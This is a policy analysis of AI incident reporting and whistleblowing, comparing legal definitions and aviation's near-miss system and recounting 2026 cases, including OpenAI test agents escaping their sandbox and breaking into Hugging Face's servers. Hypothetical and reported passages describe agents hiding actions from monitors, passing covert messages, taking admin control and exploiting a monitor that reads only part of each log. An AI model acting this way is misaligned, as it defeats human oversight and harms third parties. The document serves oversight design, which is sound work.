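Two laws with the same reporting deadline can give officials very different information because they define an incident differently. The table applies three definitions to five invented events.

| Event | California, and New York from January | EU rules for general-purpose models | Federal voluntary guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heron tries an expired password on a system outside its task | No | No | Yes, as a near miss |
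| Heron copies another company's files; nobody is hurt | No, unless it also deceived its developer in a way that qualifies | Perhaps, if the damage is serious | Yes |
| A thief copies Heron's weights; nobody is hurt | No | Yes, under the Code | No; it is an ordinary cybersecurity incident |
| Heron hides what it is doing from the developer's monitor | Yes, if this materially raises catastrophic risk | Probably not, without actual harm | Yes, if nobody instructed it |
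| A criminal uses Heron to disable a hospital's computers, and one patient dies | Probably not | Yes | No, because a person directed the attack |

None of the three covers all five events. Perhaps most surprisingly, California wouldn't require a report of the hospital attack. The developer hasn't lost control of Heron, since the model is doing what its user asked, and one death is far below the law's threshold for a catastrophic risk. European officials would probably hear about the death within ten days.

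Companies take advantage of gaps in reporting rules. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) gives the example of data-breach laws that exempted encrypted data. Companies used the exemption even when thieves had stolen the key along with the data. According to Kesari (2023), states that closed this loophole had 13.1 percent fewer consumer complaints about data breaches. This suggests that the wording of a rule can affect how well companies protect people, though states that close loopholes may also be stricter in other ways.

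Vague wording can also let companies avoid reporting. When American rules left it unclear which documents about safety defects car makers had to hand over, manufacturers denied that faults were safety-related. One later recalled its cars for those same faults. A developer could similarly argue that Heron's deception did not "materially" increase a catastrophic risk, and an emergency office with few AI specialists would struggle to dispute that.

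### A thousand anomalies

A broader definition would produce many more reports. Suppose Heron's monitoring software records 1,000 anomalies in three months, and ten of them are serious. If the developer reports all 1,000, only 1 percent of the reports will be serious.

Now suppose the developer uses a screen that catches 80 percent of the serious anomalies and wrongly flags 5 percent of the other 990. The developer sends officials about 58 reports, of which eight (about 14 percent) are serious and the rest are harmless. Officials never hear about the other two serious anomalies.

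If the office has time to investigate only 58 reports, the screen helps a great deal, because officials who picked 58 of the 1,000 at random would find fewer than one serious case on average. Officials could run their own screen instead, but they would need staff who understand the logs.

A reporting rule can miss most serious anomalies even when a high percentage of the reports are serious. Suppose only one of the ten serious anomalies injured anyone. A rule that required an injury would produce one report, and 100 percent of the reports would be serious, but officials would miss the other nine anomalies.

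The two cases that the screen misses are also more likely to be new kinds of failure, because people design a screen to recognise failures they already know about. Officials could require the developer to keep records of all 1,000 anomalies and to let them inspect 50 of the 942 it did not report. The chance of finding at least one of the two missing cases would be only about 10 percent in any quarter, but about 66 percent over ten quarterly inspections. The inspections would also give the developer a reason not to make its screen too lenient.

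Even the 1,000 anomalies are not a full count. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 percent of incidents. They also found no settled way to count the same mistake made by many copies of a model. If 300 copies of the invented model Wren make the same mistake, a developer could record one incident or 300, so two developers with equally safe models might report very different totals.

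### What near misses can reveal

In other fields, near misses far outnumber accidents. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, less than 1 percent of reported safety incidents caused major harm and 82 percent caused none. Another estimate is that up to 300 near misses occur for every harmful event. An authority that waits for injuries therefore has few cases to learn from, and gets them only after someone has been hurt.

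The federal guidance covers near misses, which it defines as events that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident without becoming one. Hoefer thinks a collection of these reports could show which controls keep failing and which safeguards catch the failures. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) notes that the Basel II banking rules already use near misses to manage risk, and that international aviation rules require near misses to be investigated without assigning blame.

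Aviation also has an example of what can happen when news of a near miss doesn't reach the right people. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood when they could descend. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly escaped. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

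### How aviation's reporting system works

The accident led the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to create the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) in 1975. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can use it to report their own mistakes and other hazards. The FAA can fine these people or suspend their licences, so it arranged for the reports to go to the space agency NASA, which has no power over the people reporting.

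Suppose a pilot descends too early because two airports have confusingly similar instructions. She sends NASA a report with her name on a detachable strip. Specialists, including experienced pilots and controllers, read the report and may phone her for details. If the danger is urgent, they alert the FAA or whoever else can correct the instructions. Then they return the strip to her, remove any other identifying details and add the report to a public database. Analysts search the database for patterns, and NASA publishes lessons in a newsletter.

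In return, the FAA can't use the pilot's report to punish her unless it concerns an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns of her mistake another way, it can still record a violation. But it will normally waive the fine or suspension if the mistake was unintentional, she has had no recent violations and she sent her report within ten days. The 2015 information-sharing law has no such deadline.

ASRS had received more than two million reports by 2023, according to Wei and Heim. That averages about 42,000 a year since 1975, and recent years have been well above that. The volume of reports shows that people trust the system enough to use it, but it doesn't measure how common mistakes are. A rise in reports about early descents could mean more early descents or more pilots willing to admit them.

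There is good evidence that ASRS finds hazards other sources miss, and Wei and Heim conclude that it has helped aviation learn. The number of accidents it has prevented is much less certain because aircraft, training and air traffic control improved over the same decades. No comparable country went without those improvements, so there is no comparison that would isolate the effect of ASRS.

A copy of the system for American railways, in which NASA also receives the reports, has done badly. Only 23 of about 800 railway companies had joined by 2022, and some left because they thought it ineffective. Having a trusted organisation receive the reports was evidently not enough to persuade the rest to join.

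### Which parts would suit AI

Alerts are the easiest part of ASRS to copy because there are so few frontier developers that an official could phone all of them in a morning. If one developer's agent escapes through a fault in widely used network software, the others need to know about the fault, but not whose agent escaped.

Sending reports to a body that cannot punish companies should also help. CAISSI has no legal power to punish, but its closeness to the White House could make companies wary. Wei and Heim write that regulators sometimes avoid asking for incident reports that might reflect badly on their own work. An independent body would have less reason to avoid them, and CSET has proposed an independent agency to investigate significant AI incidents.

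Removing names would protect an AI company's identity far less well than a pilot's. A pilot who reports an early descent could be any of thousands, but a report that 300 copies of a small model broke into a practice hospital network might identify Wren's developer to anyone who follows the industry. With only six possible companies, the month of a product launch could be enough to identify the right one. The receiver could wait until three developers had reported similar events and then publish one combined account. This would give companies more privacy but delay the lesson for everyone else.

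Protection from penalties would also matter less to AI companies than it does to pilots. Reporting a mistake may save a pilot's licence, but a developer whose model tries an expired password usually faces no penalty anyway. The developer will worry more about lawsuits, bad publicity and competitors, none of which the aviation waiver addresses.

Competition may also discourage AI developers from reporting voluntarily, according to Wei and Heim. They add that labour unions, which help run some of the FAA's other voluntary programmes, barely exist in the AI industry. An individual engineer might report what her company would rather keep quiet, but she would need protection from her employer. Even if her report were anonymous, her employer could often guess who she was because so few people work on each system.

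### Narrow duties or early notice

The Frontier Model Forum wants incident-reporting duties to use specific harm categories or thresholds, and wants the companies that must report to help write them. It argues that vague definitions would lead companies to report different things. It also warns that tight deadlines can force companies to report before they know the cause, which makes the reports unreliable.

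The example of 1,000 anomalies supports the Forum's worry that a broad duty to report would bury serious cases, at least when the office has few staff. The Forum is also right that such a duty doesn't give anyone the capacity to respond. A shorter legal deadline achieves very little if the emergency office receives a warning on Friday evening and nobody can understand it until Wednesday.

Supporters of broader duties care more about the events a narrow rule leaves out. Sidhu and colleagues describe proposals to require reporting of all incidents and near misses. One reason is that harms that look trivial in one place may be serious when added together. Hoefer cites GovAI's recommendation that governments extend reporting to near misses and encourage companies to report early and candidly.

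Hoefer also thinks companies may be less than candid, because a thorough report could help someone sue or prosecute them. Their lawyers will want to spend longer on a report that could appear in court, so requiring a full account within 72 hours may produce a carefully worded one that contains almost no information.

The two sides disagree less if the rule requires first a short notice that helps others protect themselves, then a report that explains the cause. The Forum's complaint about tight deadlines applies mainly to the second report, because a company can say that an agent has escaped before knowing why. Wei and Heim suggest this two-report approach for severe AI incidents.

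Under the EU's Code, companies report incidents in stages. According to the Future of Life Institute, signatories must send a first report within 2 to 15 days, updates every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Under the European Commission's draft template, they give the likely cause at first and the definite cause later. California allows developers to amend their first report but doesn't require it.

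Heron's escape shows how an early notice could help other developers. Suppose a second developer uses the same network software, and its agent escapes through the same fault on 14 February. If Heron's developer sends a notice within 72 hours of finding the traces on 2 February, officials can warn the second developer on 5 February, nine days before the escape. If Heron's developer takes the full 15 days, the warning arrives on 17 February, three days after the escape.

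The first notice would need only a few facts: what the agent did, when staff found out, whether it is still happening, who else might be exposed and whom to call. Sidhu and colleagues mention the useful idea of marking each date as known, estimated or unknown, so that a company can report without waiting for exact dates or guessing them. The company should also be able to withdraw a mistaken notice without penalty.

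A sensible rule would require this short notice whenever an agent breaks out of its limits and reaches someone else's system, as in Heron's break-in, even if nobody is hurt. It would leave most failed attempts, such as the expired password, to a voluntary scheme backed by records that officials can inspect. The rule would still miss some serious cases. It would also need a fixed deadline for the final analysis. Under the Code, the 60 days begin only when the company has resolved the incident, so a company that keeps the case open can send updates every four weeks and never finish explaining the cause.

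## Informal contacts and employees who speak up

An engineer who suspects a problem with a model often has nothing to enter on an incident form, which requires an event, a date and a reason why the event qualifies. A lawyer also usually reads the form before it leaves the company. The engineer can raise a suspicion by phone without any of this, as long as the person she calls understands the problem.

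An official would want to hear from three researchers at Heron's developer. One suspects that the model behaves better when it can tell that someone is testing it. Another has results from the first nine novices in a laboratory trial that will eventually include 200. The third remembers seeing traces of a second server in January's break-in, while the company's official account mentions files copied from one. No rule would clearly require the company to report the first two researchers' information, which may turn out to be nothing, and the third researcher could be misremembering.

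People share concerns about deployment risks only with someone they trust. The Frontier Model Forum warns that information sharing quickly loses its value if participants fear penalties, lawsuits or giving competitors an advantage.

### Calls, briefings, workshops and interviews

| Channel | Who has access | How fast it works | What record remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls between researchers and officials | People who already know each other | Within a day | Usually none, or one person's notes |
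| Private briefings | Senior staff, and the officials a company invites | Days or weeks | Slides and perhaps minutes |
| Conferences and workshops | Anyone invited or registered, including academics and small firms | Months, because organisers fix the date in advance | A programme and sometimes a summary |
| Regular staff interviews | Employees who volunteer or whom the interviewers select | Up to three months, if interviews are quarterly | Notes or transcripts without names |

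Calls are the fastest of the four, but they depend on two particular people staying in their jobs. Suppose an official has one good contact at each of six developers, and a fifth of the people on each side change jobs every year. The chance that both people in a pair are still in their jobs is 64 percent (0.8 × 0.8) after one year and about 26 percent after three, which leaves one or two of the six contacts on average. The American testing centre has high turnover, so it probably loses contacts faster than this.

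In a private briefing, the company decides what officials hear. It may send a head of policy who presents 20 accurate slides but has never run a test. Officials can't tell what the company left out, for the same reason that buyers in Dye's model can't interpret a seller's silence. They would learn more from half an hour with the engineer who ran the test with the worst results, preferably without her manager present. But briefings reach people with authority, which calls often don't, and in a crisis they may be the only channel available, as in the improvised talks of June 2026 over Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

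Conferences and workshops are open to people who have no contacts yet. But nobody is likely to describe an unfixed weakness to a crowd as large as the one at NIST's May workshop on incidents. Organisers of smaller meetings often use the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may repeat what they hear but not reveal who said it. Listeners may still guess which company a speaker means, as with anonymous incident reports. The main benefit of a workshop may be that people meet there and contact each other directly months later.

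### Asking the staff every three months

Akash Wasil and co-authors proposed in 2024 that governments regularly interview employees of frontier developers about capabilities and risks. The interviews would be semi-structured, with the same core questions for everyone and room to follow up on interesting answers. Repeating the questions would let officials compare companies and notice changes, which is difficult with occasional calls.

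Suppose officials ask ten people at Heron's developer each quarter how likely one of the company's agents is to get past its limits in the next six months. The median answer is 10 percent in the first quarter, 12 percent in the second and 35 percent in the third. Nobody has revealed a secret, and the staff may be wrong, but the officials now have a good reason to ask the company what changed over the summer.

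Some AI company employees will give academic researchers anonymous interviews. For *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), researchers interviewed participants for 40 to 60 minutes each in August and September 2025, including at least 11 current and former research scientists from frontier companies. They discussed whether AI would automate AI research, how companies make deployment decisions, and what limits regulators should set.

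The researchers recorded the interviews on Google Meet. A government asking Google's employees about Google would need to use another service. It would also need to avoid identifying small groups in its results. If only four people work on Heron's monitoring and one of them says it is poor, a report that attributes this to "a member of the monitoring team" gives her employer a one-in-four chance of guessing who she is.

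Interviews would take little staff time compared with testing. Interviewing ten people at each of six developers four times a year would mean 240 interviews. If each took six hours, including preparation and notes, the total would be 1,440 hours, less than one full-time employee works in a year.

The choice of interviewees is a bigger problem than the cost. If the company chooses, it will probably pick contented employees, while an open invitation will attract the most worried. Interviewers could select employees at random from a staff list, but they would need the company's consent to get it. Employees might also refuse to be interviewed because they aren't sure what their contracts allow them to say. The company could remove that worry by telling its staff in writing that they may answer the government's questions.

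### How a warning stalls

For an informal warning to be useful, an official has to understand it, check it against another source, protect the person who gave it, and take it to someone with authority. Any of these steps can fail even if nobody decides to ignore the warning.

On 24 February an engineer at Heron's developer notices that the monitoring software reads only the first 2,000 lines of each log. Heron's longest tasks produce 50,000 lines, so nobody is checking most of what it does on them. The company recently told officials in a briefing that it monitors all its agents. Her manager promises to look into the problem after the launch. That evening she phones a former colleague who now works at UK AISI.

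He believes her but writes nothing down. On 26 February he asks for a sample log, and she refuses because she has signed a confidentiality agreement. On 3 March he tells his team leader, who asks for the source and the evidence. He won't name her and has no evidence, so the team leader doesn't raise it with the director. On 10 March he moves to another department, and his successor inherits his files but knows nothing about the call. Heron goes to selected partners on 19 March.

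One official had known about the weakness for 23 days before that. But the director, who could have raised it with the company's leaders, had not heard of it, so there was no warning time.

The official could have written a half-page note on the first evening, separating what the engineer saw (the 2,000-line limit) from what she feared (that Heron had misbehaved further down). He could have left her name out and told one trusted deputy how to reach her. The note would then have remained useful after he changed jobs.

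UK AISI could also have checked the claim without a secret document by asking every developer it works with how much of each log their monitors read. Heron's developer would have had to answer, refuse or lie. The question wouldn't have pointed to the engineer, because every developer would have received it.

A second source helps only if it is independent of the first. Suppose 30 percent of warnings from engineers are correct, and a second engineer who checks for herself would confirm 80 percent of the correct ones and 20 percent of the wrong ones. Her agreement raises the chance that a warning is correct from 30 to about 63 percent. If she only repeats what the first engineer told her, the chance stays at 30 percent.

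Sometimes a warning reaches people with authority and still achieves nothing. Two OpenAI employees told executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing, months before OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. This account comes from a letter by 20 House Democrats citing The New York Times, as reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026). The lawmakers also wrote that OpenAI didn't mention the warnings when it replied to earlier questions from Congress on 31 August. If the employees hadn't spoken up, Congress would have had little reason to think that reply was incomplete.

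### Who exposes misconduct

There is better evidence about employees who expose fraud than about those who expose dangerous AI. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Of the cases that the companies did not reveal themselves, employees exposed about 17 percent. The media and industry regulators exposed 13 percent each, auditors 10 percent, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the main regulator of American financial markets, 7 percent.

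Of the employees who exposed fraud and whose names became known, 82 percent were fired, quit under pressure or had their duties changed significantly. Financial rewards seem to have made employees more likely to speak up. In health care, where people who report fraud against the government can receive part of the money it recovers, employees exposed 41 percent of the fraud cases, compared with 14 percent in other industries.

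The sample contains only frauds that somebody discovered, so it can't show what share of all frauds employees reveal. Unlike most AI risks, fraud is illegal and often leaves money to recover. Rewards based on AI penalties would be small under current American law. If California gave informants up to 30 percent of a penalty, as the SEC does, the largest reward for a single violation of SB 53 would be $300,000.

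An employee of a frontier developer may have a lot of money to lose by speaking up. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. Such an agreement forbids even accurate criticism of the company that reveals no secrets. OpenAI backed down after journalists reported on the agreement's terms.

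In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked companies to give up agreements that bar criticism about risks, create an anonymous way for employees to raise concerns with boards and regulators, and not punish employees who went public after other routes had failed. The four signatories who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously.

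Confidentiality agreements are harder to give up, because companies have secrets to protect. Since 2016, American law has allowed employees to give trade secrets to an official in confidence when reporting a suspected violation of law. The 2,000-line limit on Heron's monitor may not violate any law, so the engineer couldn't safely rely on that exception. The signatories of the 2024 letter complained that whistleblower laws in general have the same limitation.

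### The OpenAI dismissals of 2026

OpenAI fired three safety researchers in autumn 2026. It had reportedly checked their personal phones and found that they used disappearing messages in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company called their conduct a "breach of trust" and said it had fired them for breaking its rules on sensitive information. The researchers said they had never given confidential information to anyone outside OpenAI.

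Outsiders can't settle this dispute from what the two sides have published. Disappearing messages make it harder to settle because neither the company nor the researchers have a full record of what was said. Using them is sensible for someone who fears retaliation, but it also deletes the evidence she might need to show she kept the company's secrets.

The dismissals may matter most for the employees who remain. The fired researchers warned of a "chilling" effect on them (Dent, 2026, *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*). If, for example, 20 employees would each have made one informal call a year to an outside expert or official, and half now decide against it, officials lose ten possible warnings a year and can't know which ones. This could happen even if OpenAI's account is entirely correct, because other employees know only that someone talked to an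 outsider and lost their job.

It is also hard to prove why a company has dismissed someone. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior OpenAI safety executive who lost her job in January 2026, within weeks of objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said the dismissal had nothing to do with her objections and accused her of misconduct, which she denies. A whistleblower law can help by requiring the employer to show that it would have dismissed the person even if they had not spoken up.

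### What the law protects

| Measure | Who it is for | What they can report | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| EU AI Office's reporting tool | People with a work connection to an AI company | Suspected breaches of the EU AI Act | Open since November 2025; EU protection against retaliation was due to cover such reports from 2 August 2026 |
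| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (US) | Current and former AI employees | Security weaknesses, violations of law, and substantial and specific dangers to the public | Still a bill |

SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing these employees or using contracts to silence them. They may take their concerns to California's attorney general, a federal authority or a manager, among others. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting process, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and inform directors every quarter.

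The engineer who phoned UK AISI might get no protection from these rules. They don't cover her if her job is to make Heron faster and she found the monitor's limit by accident. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments to the bill narrowed the group of employees covered. She would also have been safer calling CAISI, because UK AISI is not a federal authority. And a monitor that reads too little may not meet the law's definition of a catastrophic risk.

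She would have a stronger case if the company's published safety framework promised to monitor everything its agents do, because failing to follow that framework violates SB 53. California's general whistleblower law could then protect her whatever her job is. But she would have to work out whether she is protected, or pay a lawyer to do it, before making a five-minute call.

The EU AI Office's tool is better designed for checking a claim. A person can report anonymously in any official EU language, and the office can send questions to an encrypted inbox without learning who she is. For example, an official could ask which version of the monitor she saw and get the answer the next day. However, the safeguards against retaliation depend on the employment laws of EU countries, which would offer little protection to an engineer in San Francisco.

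Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the American bill on 15 May 2025 with five co-sponsors from both parties. The U.S. Senate's official record of the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) shows that the bill went to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions. It had moved no further by June 2026, according to the bill tracker Legisletter's *S. 1792*. That month Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Neither version appears to have become law by early December.

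The bill would let employees warn Congress, the Justice Department or their own managers. Those who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back and double their lost pay. Sayidali and colleagues think the bill's most important feature is that employees could report a "substantial and specific" danger without having to identify a broken law. That standard has protected federal government employees for decades. It would probably cover reports about a monitor that misses most of what a dangerous agent does, though a company could argue that a gap in monitoring isn't a danger until the agent does something harmful.

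State officials are seeking reports from AI workers under existing laws. In September 2026, New York's attorney general urged AI workers to report unsafe or illegal practices through the office's secure portal, which accepts anonymous complaints, according to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026). New York is a good place to start because, as Sayidali and colleagues note, most state laws protect only reports of illegal conduct, but New York's is an exception.

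### Warning in public

Employees can also issue warnings publicly. On 28 July 2026, staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI research. It had 1,134 signatures that day (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and more than 1,200 by the next day.

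Signing in large numbers protects employees, because a company can dismiss three researchers but would struggle to dismiss several hundred. Senior people also signed, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and the Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan, so junior colleagues had little reason to fear for their jobs. In 2024, by contrast, there were anonymous signatories from OpenAI.

John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed the statement because it helps establish common knowledge. An engineer who worries alone may assume her colleagues disagree. Once 1,200 people have signed, she knows that many others share her concern, and they know that she knows, which makes it easier for any of them to raise it at a meeting.

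Signing the statement took less courage than disclosing information about a particular product would have. Anthropic had already called for a globally coordinated pause mechanism on 4 June, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), so its employees were asking for something close to company policy. The signatories also revealed no test result or incident. Officials who read the statement learned that many insiders were worried about the speed of AI research, which is important, but they did not learn which model to test first.

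A single person can attract even more attention. Jacob Coxon, who had researched model training for three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that AI could become too powerful for humans to control. The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) reports that his letter got more than 100 million views within days, and credits it with bringing three senators with opposing views on AI behind the same bill. The speaker of New York's city council then asked him to testify at a hearing on 5 October, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026).

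Few resignations have this much effect. Barrett (2026) reported in *AI safety shake-up* that researchers had also left OpenAI and Anthropic with public warnings in February. Someone who resigns also loses access to the evidence, so she can tell officials what she saw before she left but not what is happening now. When the concern is a specific weakness, a private warning from someone still at the company is usually more useful than a resignation.

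### When to write it down

Informal contact is fast and candid. The engineer could explain the monitor's weakness in five minutes, while a company letter might take three weeks and contain much less information. Some of the disadvantages fall on people outside the conversation, such as small developers trying to guess what the White House's unpublished framework requires. An official who hears about Heron in the morning and talks to a rival in the afternoon may also reveal something unintentionally.

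Unverified claims can also do harm. An engineer who lost an argument with the monitoring team may sincerely exaggerate its mistakes. If officials delay Heron because of one call, the company gets no chance to answer the accusation, and other employees with grudges learn that they can cause a delay by calling.

People can reasonably leave a conversation unrecorded until one of them wants someone else to act on it. The researcher's hunch that Heron behaves better under test doesn't need to be written down while an official thinks about how to test it. But the official needs to write down the gap in the monitor as soon as they want the director to phone the company about it. The government also needs to write down anything it promises. If an official tells Heron's developer by phone that it may launch without another test, other developers should be able to find out that such permission exists.

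The main objection to keeping notes of informal contacts is that people talk less freely if they know someone may write down what they say. A journalist or a court might later obtain the note, as with companies' own reports. Officials can reduce the problem by telling the caller at the start what they will record, leaving out her name and any detail that only she could know, and letting her correct the note. For casual conversations, they could record only the date, the organisations and the subject, much as British ministers publish lists of their meetings.

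A written note also makes the agency less dependent on one friendship, especially if two officials know how to reach the caller. In the Heron example, UK AISI could have had an anonymous note by 26 February and sent its question about monitors to every developer by 3 March. The company would then have had 16 days to repair the monitor before the first partners got the model.

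## Did the warnings come in time? Cases from 2026

Heron's warning times can be exact because its dates are invented. Warning times for real incidents are harder to measure because companies rarely publish the date they first told an official, though they usually publish the date they announced the incident and often the date they discovered it.

### Anthropic's Mythos models

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release its model Claude Mythos Preview to the public. The model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) wrote that the company wanted to give the software industry time to prepare. On 7 April Anthropic (2026) announced Project Glasswing, a programme to secure critical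 software with eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation.

On 9 June Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class for general use, so the partners had at least 63 days' warning. It is unclear when Anthropic discovered how good the model was at hacking, or when it first told the US government.

Those 63 days helped companies that write software more than those that only use it. If Microsoft took 40 days to fix a flaw and a hospital took another 30 to install the fix, the hospital would finish a week after Fable 5's launch. Anthropic's safeguards on Fable 5, which passed some requests to a weaker model, might protect the hospital during that week, but they would not stop attackers from using a rival's model with the same skill.

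In June, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws, though it was unclear how much the model improved on finding them in practice. An official extrapolating only from published test scores would have expected this skill in about November. Anthropic's April announcement gave a much earlier warning, through a channel the company designed itself.

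The US government raised the alarm on 12 June, when it ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, "whether inside or outside the United States". According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), the order cited national security, and a US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent it. Anthropic turned both models off for everyone, including Americans. A service that doesn't know which of its users are foreign has few other ways to comply. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide to the order, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises developers to consider whether they now need to check their users' nationality.

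Anthropic disputed that verbal evidence of a jailbreak justified recalling models that businesses were already using, according to WinBuzzer's *U.S. Order Forces Anthropic to Suspend Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Verbal evidence is quick to give, but engineers need the prompts to reproduce a jailbreak and test a fix. Customers lost access to the models without notice, and Anthropic restored them on 30 June.

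Whether the exchange between officials and Anthropic failed depends on when officials learned of the jailbreak and when they told the company, and neither date is known. If a government tester found it in May, a message before 9 June would have let Anthropic fix the model before launch, and CAISI already had an agreement with the company for that purpose. If the jailbreak was first found on 11 June, officials acted within a day, and nobody could have warned Anthropic before the launch.

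### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill escaped from their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI's technical report of 26 August shows that its staff had seen signs of trouble well before the break-in began on 11 July.

| Date | What staff saw | What they did | Days before the break-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Agents passing messages and reaching the internet without permission | Unclear whom they told | 46 |
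| 27 June | An alert about agents scanning the internal network | Traced it to a hacking test and advised that the test need not stop | 14 |
| 5 July | Agents with administrator control of an internal software service | Shut the service down, rebuilt it and resumed hacking tests on 7 July | 6 |

Two groups of staff had seen agents using the service to pass messages. But the leaders handling the 5 July incident didn't know about the messages or understand their significance, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists the messages among several warning signs that the company missed or did not act on. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some of these signs could have led to an earlier response. If the House Democrats' letter is right, two employees had also told executives months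 earlier that monitoring was poor.

Outsiders could have done little with the June and July signs, because those signs did not point to a target. But OpenAI's investigation found that on 13 and 26 May, agents had used login tokens (which work like passwords) that Hugging Face users had left exposed online. OpenAI has no evidence connecting the 26 May activity to the later break-in, and it is unclear whether anyone noticed the tokens at the time. Still, in July the agents started with 14 exposed tokens of the same kind. If Hugging Face had been warned in May, it could have searched for such tokens and cancelled them.

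OpenAI did give one outside company an early and accurate warning. On 6 July it told JFrog, which makes the software service, about the flaw the agents had used to take control. Two days later the agents got out through a different flaw in the same product, which the warning had not covered.

Hugging Face discovered the break-in without OpenAI's help. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) of 16 July, it described an attack by autonomous AI agents and said it had told law enforcement, but it didn't know whose agents they were. It had first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the material because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on its own computers. OpenAI later gave Hugging Face access to its programme for trusted security teams, though access a week earlier would have helped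 more.

Accounts differ on when OpenAI and Hugging Face first communicated. OpenAI says it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, as a customer worried about its own data. Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*, relaying Reuters, gives the date as 20 July and cites Hugging Face's co-founder Thomas Wolf among its sources. Both could be true if the first message was a routine enquiry that got no real answer. OpenAI told Reuters that the Reuters story contained several inaccuracies but didn't specify them.

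On 19 July an OpenAI monitoring tool raised an alert about the company's network, and staff began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on another company's service. By the time they asked Hugging Face, it had already replaced two of those credentials and found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. The two security teams shared their findings directly and connected them within a day.

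OpenAI warned Hugging Face on 20 July, nine days after the incident on 11 July. OpenAI took eight days to notice that something was wrong and one more to tell Hugging Face. A rule requiring faster reporting of known incidents could have saved at most one day.

The owners of other services may have waited longer for a warning. In updates to its 21 July announcement, OpenAI (2026) said the agents had also used four accounts on four other services, and that it was notifying the owners directly. It is unclear when each owner was told, but the agents were using one of the accounts by 9 July, so the warning to that service's owner came at least ten days after the use began.

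It is also unclear when OpenAI first told the government. A White House official confirmed on 23 July that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had been briefed, according to Reuters' *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue* (2026). KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* cites an OpenAI spokesperson who said the company had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities, again without giving a date. Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI made contact about the attack, but it couldn't name the attacker. If OpenAI had told a federal office on 5 July that its agents had taken over an internal service, an official who then read Hugging Face's report might have connected the two by 16 July, identifying the source four days sooner but still after the break-in.

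California said the event did not meet the reporting threshold in SB 53, according to the news site Mission Local. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI has since asked for a stricter law. The starting date of a reporting deadline would matter more than its length. A 15-day deadline counted from the discovery on 20 July would have ended on 4 August, two weeks after OpenAI had disclosed the event publicly. Counted from the 27 June alert, it would have ended on 12 July, a day after the break-in began, while a 72-hour deadline would have ended on 30 June. Only a rule covering near misses could have produced a report that early, and someone would still have had to understand the report and persuade OpenAI to stop the tests.

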